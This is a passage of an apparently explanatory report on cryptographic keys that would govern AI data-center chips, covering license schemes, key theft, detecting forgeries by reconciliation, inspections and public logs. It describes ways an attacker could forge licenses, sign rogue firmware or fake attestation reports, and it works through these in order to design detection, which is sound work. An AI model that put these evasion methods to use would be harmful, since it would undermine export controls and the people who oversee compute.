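# Detecting the theft of AI chip governance keys and replacing the keys in deployed chips

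## The keys that would govern an AI chip, and what their theft means

A governance key is a secret cryptographic key whose signatures control what an AI chip may do. AI chips here are the data center processors, many designed by the American company NVIDIA, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Several researchers have proposed designing these chips to work only with fresh permission from the keyholder, which might be a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states. A smuggled chip would then stop working when its permission ran out, wherever it was, and a government alarmed by a new AI capability could withhold permission more widely.

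The scheme depends on keeping the key secret. A thief can copy a key without removing the original, so the owner sees nothing missing, and chips keep accepting the key's signatures until someone makes them stop. Responding to a theft requires detecting it and then getting millions of installed chips to reject the key, when some are offline and some are in an adversary's hands. How hard each task is depends on which key the thief has and what a chip does with a signature.

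No company or government has publicly reported running a large fleet of AI chips under such permissions. Public knowledge of them comes from published designs and from documentation of the security functions in today's chips.

### Signatures and the keys that make them

These proposals rest mainly on public-key signatures. The signer generates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key, and uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits that exact message and was made with the matching secret key. As long as the algorithm is sound, nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one, so every chip can safely store the public key. But the check doesn't show who used the secret key. A license that a thief signs with a stolen key passes the same check as one the regulator signs, and inspecting the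 signature more closely won't reveal the difference.

Three secret keys matter for an AI chip. The license key signs licenses, which are messages that let a chip run for a stated time or amount of work. (These are separate from the export licenses companies need to ship chips abroad.) A thief who has this key can write unlimited valid licenses. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key signs firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the chip. A thief who has it can write firmware that omits the license check and that chips will load as genuine. Each chip also has its own device identity key, which the manufacturer certifies and the chip uses to sign statements about itself. A thief who extracts this key can make another machine pass for that chip and, for instance, falsely report that the chip is in an approved data center.

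The damage depends on which key is stolen. With a device identity key, a thief can forge statements from only one chip, unless they also steal the key the manufacturer uses to certify chips, which would let them create identities for chips that don't exist. A stolen license key lets the thief run any chip they can obtain, but gives them no power over other people's chips, because the published designs stop a chip by withholding licenses and have no "off" message to forge. The firmware-signing key is the most dangerous of the three. A thief can use it to sign firmware that removes the license check, or firmware that disables or spies on other people's chips if they find a way to install it.

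### How a chip would check a license

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes the simplest detailed scheme. It develops offline licensing, an idea that earlier reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues had sketched. "Offline" means the chip needs no network connection. Its owner can collect a license by email or from a web portal and carry it to the machine.

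Petrie's license is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three entries. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use the license, the license ID is a serial number, and the allowance is a number of clock cycles. He chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they track running time closely, which is enough if the aim is only to switch chips on or off. His example license grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last a little under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

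The chip goes through these steps:

1. At power-on it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, and starts only if the signature is valid.
2. It looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The device ID must match the chip's own, the license ID must be higher than that of any license used before, the allowance must be reasonable (a negative number is not), and the signature must verify under the regulator's public key.
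3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and does no computation.
4. If one passes, the chip records the license ID as used, adds the allowance to a meter, and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The device ID stops an owner from running a thousand chips on one license. The license ID stops an owner from reusing a license, but only if the owner can't undo changes to the chip's record of used licenses. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, an owner can save the memory's contents before using a license and write them back afterwards, which erases the record of that use. Signing the record does not help, because the earlier contents also carry a valid signature. Petrie considers spare fuses a better place for the record. These are bits of on-chip memory that can be written once and never reset, and a chip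 may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one used per license, a chip with a five-year life could take a new license only about every 18 days. Longer licenses also mean a longer wait before a regulator's refusal to issue a new one takes effect.

None of this hinders someone with the license key. The device ID isn't secret, because owners need to read it to apply for licenses. The thief copies it into a license file, uses the next higher number as the license ID, enters a modest allowance and signs the file. They can also sign several years' worth of licenses at once, numbered in ascending order.

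The scheme depends on three functions that have uses far beyond licensing. Secure boot, the check in step 1, refuses firmware without a valid signature. It starts from the chip's root of trust, the part that stores a public key or key hash and on which every later check relies. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer's signature protects that key from alteration. A thief with the firmware-signing key could replace the regulator's key with their own.

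Secure boot alone would still accept last year's firmware, which has a valid signature but no license check. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up, and the chip will not load firmware with a version number below it. The owner has to raise the counter after installing the new firmware, and a regulator will want proof that this happened. Attestation provides it through a report on the chip's identity, firmware version and state, signed with the chip's device identity key. Petrie would also use attestation to show that owners are using up their licenses and not stockpiling them. Someone who has extracted a chip's identity key can forge these reports.

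He argues that the manufacturer should probably not decide who gets a license, because it has a commercial interest in the decision, though its servers could distribute the licenses. The license key and the firmware-signing key would then be held by two different institutions. That separation is sensible, but a thief could still defeat the restriction with either key alone.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He acknowledged that an owner with good equipment could attack the hardware if the quicker approach were used. For chips without secure memory for used license IDs, he suggested that the chip generate a request containing random data for the regulator to sign. A year later, this became the main idea of a different design.

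### Licenses tied to a random number

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the license check from firmware into the circuitry. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, would sit among the chip's computing logic. Each would block a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, unless a valid license had arrived recently. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 data-center chip.

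A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number (a nonce), which the owner passes to the license issuer. The issuer signs a license valid only for that number. The block verifies the license, adds the allowance, counts down with each operation, and cuts off its piece of logic when the allowance reaches zero. The block does not need to store past licenses to reject them, because they carry old numbers. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier license at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

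The random number only slightly inconveniences someone with a full copy of the license key, who can read the numbers off their chips, sign them and load the resulting licenses. It matters much more when an attacker can use the key only for a while. Under the 2024 design, an afternoon's access to the regulator's signing system is enough to produce years of licenses for thousands of chips. Under the 2025 design, nobody can prepare a license for a number that no block has generated yet, so the attacker can sign licenses only for numbers they already have, and the allowance from those licenses disappears when the chip loses power. An attacker could get around this by requesting one enormous allowance and never switching the chip off, so the circuit should also cap how much a single license can add.

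However, the later design requires the license key to be in almost constant use. Petrie's calculation of the chance of a repeat assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, from a system that has to accept outside requests around the clock. A regulator using the 2024 design could sign a month of licenses in one batch and keep the key disconnected the rest of the time. The later design therefore limits what an intruder can take from the signing system, but makes that system busier and more exposed to attack. Longer-lasting licenses would reduce the number of signatures needed, and Petrie already wants licenses to last for days so that owners have time to restore a broken connection.

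He also considers an attacker destroying every copy of the license key, which would permanently disable the chips. He therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, although each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

### Copied, misused or broken

The standard place to keep such a key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without releasing it. Petrie recommends these modules for license keys, along with strict physical access controls and a quorum rule, which requires several independent parties to cooperate before a message is valid. He would also give different batches of chips different license keys, so that one stolen key would not work on every chip. People use "compromised key" for three different events, and how much these measures help depends on which one has occurred.

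The first is that someone copies the key. They can then sign anything on their own computer, and the issuer's systems will have no record of it. Tightening the issuer's security at that point is too late to help, because the copy works until chips stop accepting the key. The only full remedy is re-keying, which means revoking the old key (making chips reject it) and replacing it with a new one.

When someone misuses the signing service, the key never leaves the hardware security module. An intruder with stolen credentials, or an employee with real ones, submits something that should not be signed, and the module signs it. The module can't prevent this, because its purpose is to sign what authorized users submit. Petrie gives the example of an attacker who gets an employee of the chip manufacturer to put a backdoor into the firmware or produce a modified version. Revoking the attacker's access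 stops new signatures, which it would not do if the key had been copied, but existing signatures remain valid. If the attacker got only one piece of rogue firmware signed, the manufacturer may be able to keep the key and raise the rollback counter past that version, at least on chips whose owners install the update. A careful attacker would anticipate this and give the rogue firmware a very high version number. The manufacturer also has to be confident that the key never left the module before deciding to keep it.

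In the third case, someone finds a weakness in the signature algorithm and can forge signatures, or compute the secret key, from public information without stealing anything. Modules, guards and quorums don't protect against this. Every key that uses the algorithm becomes insecure at once, and a new key of the same type would be just as weak. The chips need a new algorithm, which is much harder to provide if the circuit that checks signatures supports only the old one.

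This last case is harder to treat as a formality in a threat model than it was a year or two ago. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which specify algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies nonetheless now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

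AI chips are exposed to this kind of news because NVIDIA's current boot check uses RSA and Petrie's main security block uses ECDSA, two older algorithms that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can compute the secret key. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, using the company's Claude model and idle processors, factored RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged 2,048-bit keys still out of reach of ordinary computers, and NVIDIA's keys are longer than that. But he wrote more than two months before the joint statement, and new mathematics can overturn estimates based on key length.

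A post-quantum algorithm is not guaranteed to stay secure for the life of a chip either. In November, Anthropic shared new results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found no practical danger. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the group wrote that the new attack, when applied to the standards, needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than attacks already known. But the group expects the attack to improve, and advises combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which a scheme can be replaced quickly.

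Petrie reached a similar conclusion for chips and proposes mixing several types of security block on each one, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with no public-key cryptography at all. In one variant, the block and the issuer share a 256-bit secret key. In another, the block holds 10,000 secret bits, and each license must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. These variants protect against an unexpected mathematical break of public-key cryptography, but the issuer must keep a copy of every block's secret, which gives thieves another target.

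### What exists in December 2026

Secure boot is already standard on the chips that licensing would cover. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how it works on Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of NVIDIA chips. When the chip powers on, a small security processor inside it starts from unalterable memory. The driver on the host computer then sends this processor the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash (a short digital fingerprint), a public key of about 3,000 bits and a signature. The processor verifies the signature and boots that firmware, which authenticates and loads the piece after it.

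NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, also lists rollback protection and key revocation. He infers that the H100 has every hardware feature that offline licensing strictly needs, though it is unclear how much secure memory is left for recording used licenses. These chips are also already sold with attestation, as part of a confidential-computing mode that protects customers' data from the machine's operator. Petrie's design starts from an existing attestation report and adds the rollback counter's value if the report lacks it.

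The firmware-signing key and the device identity key are in daily use and worth stealing now, while the license key is hypothetical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents licensing as an option governments and developers may choose in the future if the risks warrant it, and treats verifying a chip's location as a separate mechanism.

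Industry and lawmakers are moving toward verifying where chips are. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. The announcement came just before NVIDIA's chief executive was due to face Congress over smuggling. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's description of it as a shift for the company, which had opposed tighter controls. NVIDIA has not presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to grant or withhold permission to compute.

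The main bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. By July 2026 there was a move to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three chip bills. Faisal (2026) wrote the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that the combined text could appear within the week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security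 Act will probably become law, but as of December 4 it had not.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell where exported chips have gone. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, exported chips must have, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The mechanism can be as simple as a periodic inventory at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, location signals from the chip, and company attestations, which here means statements by a company, not reports signed by a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible,"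 while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that NVIDIA's own staff told him they could do it.

None of these mechanisms is a license that a chip needs in order to run. A chip that fails an inventory or stops sending its location keeps computing, and the bill's remedy is a report to the export-control agency. The Commerce Department could require "enhanced" mechanisms later, but by Rehman's reading that could take about four years from enactment. If Commerce chooses location signals, the device identity key would become the first of the three keys to have legal significance, because a signal is good evidence about a particular chip only if no other machine could have signed it.

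## Spotting forged licenses by comparing chips with the issuer's records

A chip can't detect a license forged with a stolen license key, because the forgery can pass every check in Petrie's 2024 design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names license forgery as a major enforcement risk of offline licensing, and proposes secure key management and licenses that chips can verify cryptographically. But verification stops only forgers who lack the key. Adding more checks to the chip wouldn't help much, because a thief with the key can write whatever the chip checks for into the license.

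A license file alone can't show whether it was signed by the issuer or by someone using a stolen key. Detecting forgeries therefore requires a record of every license the issuer has signed and a way to compare it with the licenses chips have used, which accountants call reconciliation. Nobody has publicly tried this on AI chips, so most of this section works out what Petrie's designs and NVIDIA's documentation would allow. The main evidence from practice comes from the theft of a Microsoft signing key.

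### Matching licenses to a ledger

Google uses a similar check for many of its login credentials, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It gives each of these credentials a unique identifier and records it in a database at issuance, so it can later check whether it issued a credential it receives. The Board notes that this approach doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. An offline chip has a similar problem because it can't consult the issuer's database before accepting a license. The comparison has to happen later, when a forged license may have been in use for weeks.

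For chips, reconciliation would go like this:

1. Before releasing a license, the issuer enters its device ID, license ID, allowance and hash in a ledger.
2. When a chip accepts a license, it records the license ID and hash.
3. From time to time the issuer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns an attestation report that contains this number, so that the owner can't send an old report, and lists the licenses used since the last one.
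4. The issuer looks up each of those licenses. If a chip has used a license that isn't in the ledger, that is evidence of forgery.

The hash should cover the license's contents but not its signature. With ECDSA, the algorithm in Petrie's main 2025 design, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid signature on the same message without knowing the key. If the hash covered the signature, an owner could alter a genuine license this way and set off a false alarm.

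Storing the log is harder. A typical hash is 256 bits long, and a chip has few spare fuses, so the log would probably have to be kept in ordinary memory, which the owner can rewrite, with only a counter in the fuses. That could still work if the chip signs each log entry together with the counter's value. If the owner then deletes the latest entry or restores an older copy of the log, the log will no longer match the counter. For example, the log might end at entry 13 when the counter is at 14.

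Today's attestation reports don't contain the information needed for this comparison. NVIDIA's documentation page *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns about one of the company's chips, including its unique identifier, its hardware model, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is on, and whether the relevant certificates are still valid. The list has no entry for a license or for the amount of computing done, so reconciliation would require new firmware and a new report format.

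Petrie proposes attestation to guard against stockpiling. If regulators required it before issuing more licenses, they could also use it to compare chips with the issuer's records. But a forger doesn't need another genuine license, and so has no reason to send the attestation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which chips periodically send in signed certificates of their use and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes something similar for records of AI training, in which a chip would send a signed hash to a trusted server and wait for an acknowledgment before resuming work. Either arrangement would make forged licenses harder to use, as long as a different key signs the confirmations. If the license key signs them too, the thief can forge confirmations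 as well. Both arrangements also require every chip to contact the server regularly, which offline licensing was supposed to avoid.

### One chip's ledger, with and without a forgery

Suppose a chip under the 2024 design has used genuine licenses 1 to 12, each good for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or a little under a week. The issuer now signs license 13 and enters it in the ledger. The owner, who has access to a stolen license key, could do any of the following.

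| What the owner loads | Last ID in ledger | Last ID on chip | Hash of last license used | What the issuer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine license 13 | 13 | 13 | Matches | Nothing is wrong |
| Nothing yet | 13 | 12 | Matches | License 13 is unused |
| Forged license 20 | 13 | 20 | Not in ledger | Forgery, from the ID alone |
| Forged license 13 with ten times the allowance | 13 | 13 | Differs | Forgery, but only from the hash |

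The chip accepts forged license 20 because 20 is higher than 12. It then refuses genuine licenses 13 through 20. An innocent owner would complain, and the complaint might be the first sign of the theft. An owner who had forged the license would keep quiet, so the issuer would find out from the chip's next report, or when the owner asked for license 21 and couldn't explain why.

The same rule lets a thief sabotage other people's chips if the thief can load files onto the machines. A forged license with the highest possible ID would make the chip reject every genuine license from then on. A stolen license key generally gives no power over other owners' chips, but this is an exception. A sensible design would limit how far the ID can jump.

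Forged license 13 is harder to spot because the owner throws the genuine license 13 away, so the ledger and the chip both show the number 13. If chips report only license IDs, the issuer will see nothing wrong. An owner might use the forged license to build up a reserve before an expected cutoff. The issuer would believe the chip will stop within a week of its last license, when it actually has about 68 days.

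This trick fails once the issuer stops licensing the chip. The forger then has no more genuine IDs to reuse, so any further forged license must have an ID that the ledger lacks. License IDs are therefore enough to reveal a forgery when a government would most want the system to work, provided the chip still reports them honestly.

A count of all the cycles the chip has ever run would be a useful backup. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) notes that attestation can cover only quantities the hardware meters, which include clock cycles. Thirteen genuine licenses allow at most 13 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, so a chip that has run 15 × 10<sup>15</sup> must have used a forgery, even if its license log is gone. The check can still miss forgeries, because in Petrie's design a chip loses the unused part of a license when it powers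 off. A chip that has lost 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles could run the same number on forged licenses before its total exceeded what its genuine licenses allow.

A license missing from the ledger shows that someone signed it outside the normal process, but doesn't show how. The issuer would then check the hardware security module's log. If the log records the signature, someone misused the signing service. If it doesn't, and the log is complete, someone has probably copied the key or broken the signature algorithm.

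Reconciliation will also miss some misuse. If an intruder pushes a false application through the normal process, the ledger records the resulting license, so the license on the chip matches the ledger. To catch this, the issuer has to compare the ledger with the applications its staff approved.

### When chips keep no record

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design keep no record of old licenses, so the issuer has nothing to compare with its own records. After a restart, a chip that ran on forged licenses for a year looks the same as one that ran on genuine licenses. The licenses also have no sequence numbers that a forgery could disrupt.

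Petrie suggests as future work that the blocks could produce a tamper-resistant audit log, with each block attesting to the computations it has allowed. The main type of block holds only a public key, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret worth extracting. But a block that signs log entries needs a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can write false entries. Keeping one log in the controller that passes licenses to the blocks would be simpler, but the design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted.

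One of his variants does leave evidence, apparently by accident. It is for blocks that can't rely on a random number generator. The block instead builds each number from its ID and a counter in permanent memory, and the counter goes up whenever the block uses a license. About 2,000 bits of memory are enough for daily licenses over five years.

If the issuer last signed a license for count 400 and the next request from that block is for count 413, someone else must have signed the 12 licenses in between. The owner can't hide this by asking for count 401, because the block would no longer accept that license. The issuer can therefore detect the forgery without an attestation report, but only if the owner requests another genuine license.

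### Other signs of forged licenses

A chip that is still computing after its last license should have run out is either using a forged license or has had its license check disabled. One way to detect such chips is to monitor electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a working H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server but not the cooling. If licenses for a thousand such chips lapsed in March and the hall that houses them is still drawing a megawatt in May, the chips may still be running. The owner may instead have installed other equipment, so the power reading is a reason to inspect the hall but doesn't prove that the chips are in use.

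An owner who stops applying for licenses is weaker evidence of forgery, because chips break and companies retire them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes measures that would leave fewer innocent explanations for AI chips with an added processor that enforces or verifies rules. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and each device would log when it was on and off so that inspectors could ask about gaps. An issuer with such rules could list a chip for inspection if its owner stopped applying for licenses and never sent it in for destruction.

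A device ID that appears in two places suggests that someone has copied a chip's identity key into another machine. The thief can also fake location reports, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns, so those reports won't necessarily reveal the copy.

The license counter may reveal the copy instead. The counter only goes up, so if a device reports that its last license was number 20 and a week later reports number 15, the two reports can't both be accurate and come from the same chip. A careful thief would avoid this contradiction by keeping the original chip switched off.

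### How Microsoft's stolen key came to light

The 2023 theft from Microsoft shows how this kind of detection can go in practice. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, got into the email accounts of more than 500 people and 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It used forged authentication tokens, which are signed files that an email service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The group signed them with a Microsoft key created in 2016. Microsoft meant this key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software made organizations' email accept it too. The signatures were valid, so the email service let the hackers in, much as a chip would accept a forged license.

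The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had paid for a premium service that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written a rule to flag unusual patterns in that log. They saw anomalies on June 15 and several alerts the next day. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

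The first known break-in was on May 15, so the hackers had been reading email for at least a month. They may have started earlier, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft discovered on June 26, six weeks after the first known break-in, that the hackers were using tokens its identity system had never issued.

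Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It then found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

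Microsoft was better placed than any customer to discover the forgery, since the tokens should have come only from its own system. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the intrusion by itself if it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way it normally generated them. Some cloud companies put proprietary data in their tokens to help them spot forgeries. A license issuer could do the same by choosing the last few digits of each allowance according to a secret rule. A thief who had stolen only the signing key wouldn't know the rule, so an inspector who knew it could spot the forgery without access to the ledger. The Board warns against relying on this method, because an adversary may work out the pattern.

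Detection became much easier after Microsoft revoked the key. Microsoft's systems had stopped signing with it, so every new signature had to come from the hackers, who kept trying for a while. An issuer that retired its license keys on a schedule would get the same benefit, because any license signed with a retired key and dated after its retirement would be suspect, even without checking the issuer's records.

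Forged licenses would probably take longer to discover than the forged Microsoft tokens did. The State Department was a victim of the token forgery and wanted to know who was reading its email. Whoever runs a chip on a forged license benefits from it, and possibly nobody else would notice any harm, so an issuer can't count on a customer to report the problem.

### When the chip's own report is false

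Most of these checks assume that chips report honestly. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how attestation works on the H100. At start-up, the chip derives a separate key for signing reports and certifies it with the device identity key burned in at the factory. The report contains 64 measurements, which are hashes of firmware and settings. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.

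Several thefts would undermine this comparison. An owner who extracts a chip's identity key can invent any license history for that chip. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access, which a chip's owner has, lets someone defeat the chip's attestation and firmware checks. The attacker still has to repeat the work on each chip, unless they have the key that NVIDIA uses to certify chips. If someone has stolen that key, the issuer can't rely on reports from any chip certified with it until the issuer knows which certificates are genuine.

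A thief with the firmware-signing key could sign firmware that leaves forged licenses out of the log. An accurate measurement should still expose this firmware, because its hash won't be among NVIDIA's reference values. But if the firmware replaces the code that writes the report, it can supply false measurements. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine from public information which of two processors inside the chip writes the report, so outsiders can't easily judge how much an attacker would need to replace. Bugs in genuine firmware could also let the owner take control of it after start-up. A measurement taken at start-up wouldn't detect this, because it only shows which firmware the chip loaded.

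In all these cases, a clean report proves less than an incriminating one. The best evidence is the forged license itself. If it passes verification under the issuer's public key but the issuer never signed it, something has gone wrong with the key, the signing service or the algorithm, and showing this doesn't require trusting the chip. Chips should therefore keep the whole license, which is a small file, as well as its hash. The check still requires trusting the issuer's own ledger, which is one argument for public logs.

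### Random inspections

When reports can't be trusted, someone has to inspect the chips in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical verification that isn't ready yet. In Shavit's proposal, an inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its logs and looks for tampering. Most attacks on the hardware damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. To find forged licenses, the inspector would also compare the chip's license counter and stored licenses with the issuer's ledger.

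The issuer doesn't need to inspect every chip, because one forged license is enough to reveal the theft. If a fraction *f* of registered chips are running on forged licenses, a randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *m* random inspections all find clean chips is (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one forgery is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>

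If 1% of chips run on forged licenses, inspecting 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to about 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 inspections. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 inspections work about as well for five million chips as for a hundred thousand. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, particularly if owners bring them to a central site, so 300 chips would take one person less than four months.

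The formula assumes that an inspector always recognizes a forgery. If inspectors miss half of the forgeries because the owner has doctored the log or hidden the tampering well, *f* is effectively halved. In the 1% case, the chance of success with 300 inspections falls to about 78%, and it takes about 600 inspections to get back to 95%.

It also assumes that each chip is drawn independently from the whole register. Inspectors will be tempted to visit fewer sites instead, because travel is expensive. Suppose the chips are spread evenly over 100 data centers, and the forged licenses belong to all the chips in one of them, or 1% of the total. Inspectors who pick 10 data centers at random and check 30 chips in each also make 300 inspections, but they have only a 10% chance of visiting the data center with the forged licenses.

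The greatest limitation is that inspectors can only sample chips that are on the register. Aarne and Petrie note that inspecting randomly selected chips is generally feasible only if the inspectors know who owns which chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction with countries' accounting for nuclear material. If all the forged licenses are on unregistered chips, *f* is zero among the registered ones, and no number of inspections will find a forgery. This gap is serious because people with smuggled chips have the most obvious use for forged licenses.

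Parshall makes up for the lack of a register by sampling buildings. His paper considers secret AI training within the United States, using groups of 16 H100s hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. Each group would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, and roughly 235,000 sites use enough power to conceal one. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, finished within two years, would need about 130 groups. If inspectors never miss a group at a site they visit, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within those two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

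Those odds hold only for a large operation. A forger with a single group of 16 chips would have about a 97% chance of escaping detection in 6,000 such visits. The method also requires electricity data that the government can trust and the authority to enter private buildings, which it won't have in an adversary's country.

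## Public logs that expose unauthorized signatures

An issuer that checks licenses against its private ledger can detect a forgery only if it sees the forged license. With a public log, the issuer would no longer depend on the chip's owner to show it the forgery. Chips would reject any license or firmware image without proof of publication, so a thief would have to publish each forgery before using it.

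No AI chip is publicly known to work this way. The evidence comes from website certificates and software releases, which companies have logged publicly for years. The claims below about chips are extrapolations from those systems and from Petrie's designs.

### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. In 2011, a browser generally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on its list, including the Dutch company DigiNotar.

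*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, reports that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and created the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder didn't need to copy them, because anyone who controlled the servers could have the module sign false certificates whenever a key was active.

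DigiNotar discovered the intrusion through an automated test that compared issued certificates with the company's back-office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on July 19, it showed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they could find over the next eight days and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem.

They had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. For weeks, attackers used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. A Gmail user exposed it on August 28 by posting a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome caught the certificate because it had an extra built-in check for Google's sites, which visitors to most other websites didn't have.

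The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't establish that the list was complete. DigiNotar had stored its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. Its software may also have let the intruder give a false certificate the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. A forged license 13 is hard to spot for the same reason. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, so browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt by September 20.

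According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the breach helped motivate the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system in which several independent organizations keep public logs of certificates. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs some of these logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that at least two logs have received it. An intruder can still create a false certificate, but the website's owner can find it in the logs.

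### How a log proves what it contains

The operator of a log might delete an embarrassing entry or change an old one. A hash tree lets outsiders catch this without trusting the operator. For a log with eight entries, it works like this:

1. The operator computes a hash of each entry, then hashes the results in pairs. This turns eight hashes into four, then two, then one, called the root. Any change to an entry, or to the order of the entries, changes the root.
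2. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. The result is a signed tree head.
3. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1–2 and one for entries 5–8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the answer with the signed root. This is an inclusion proof.
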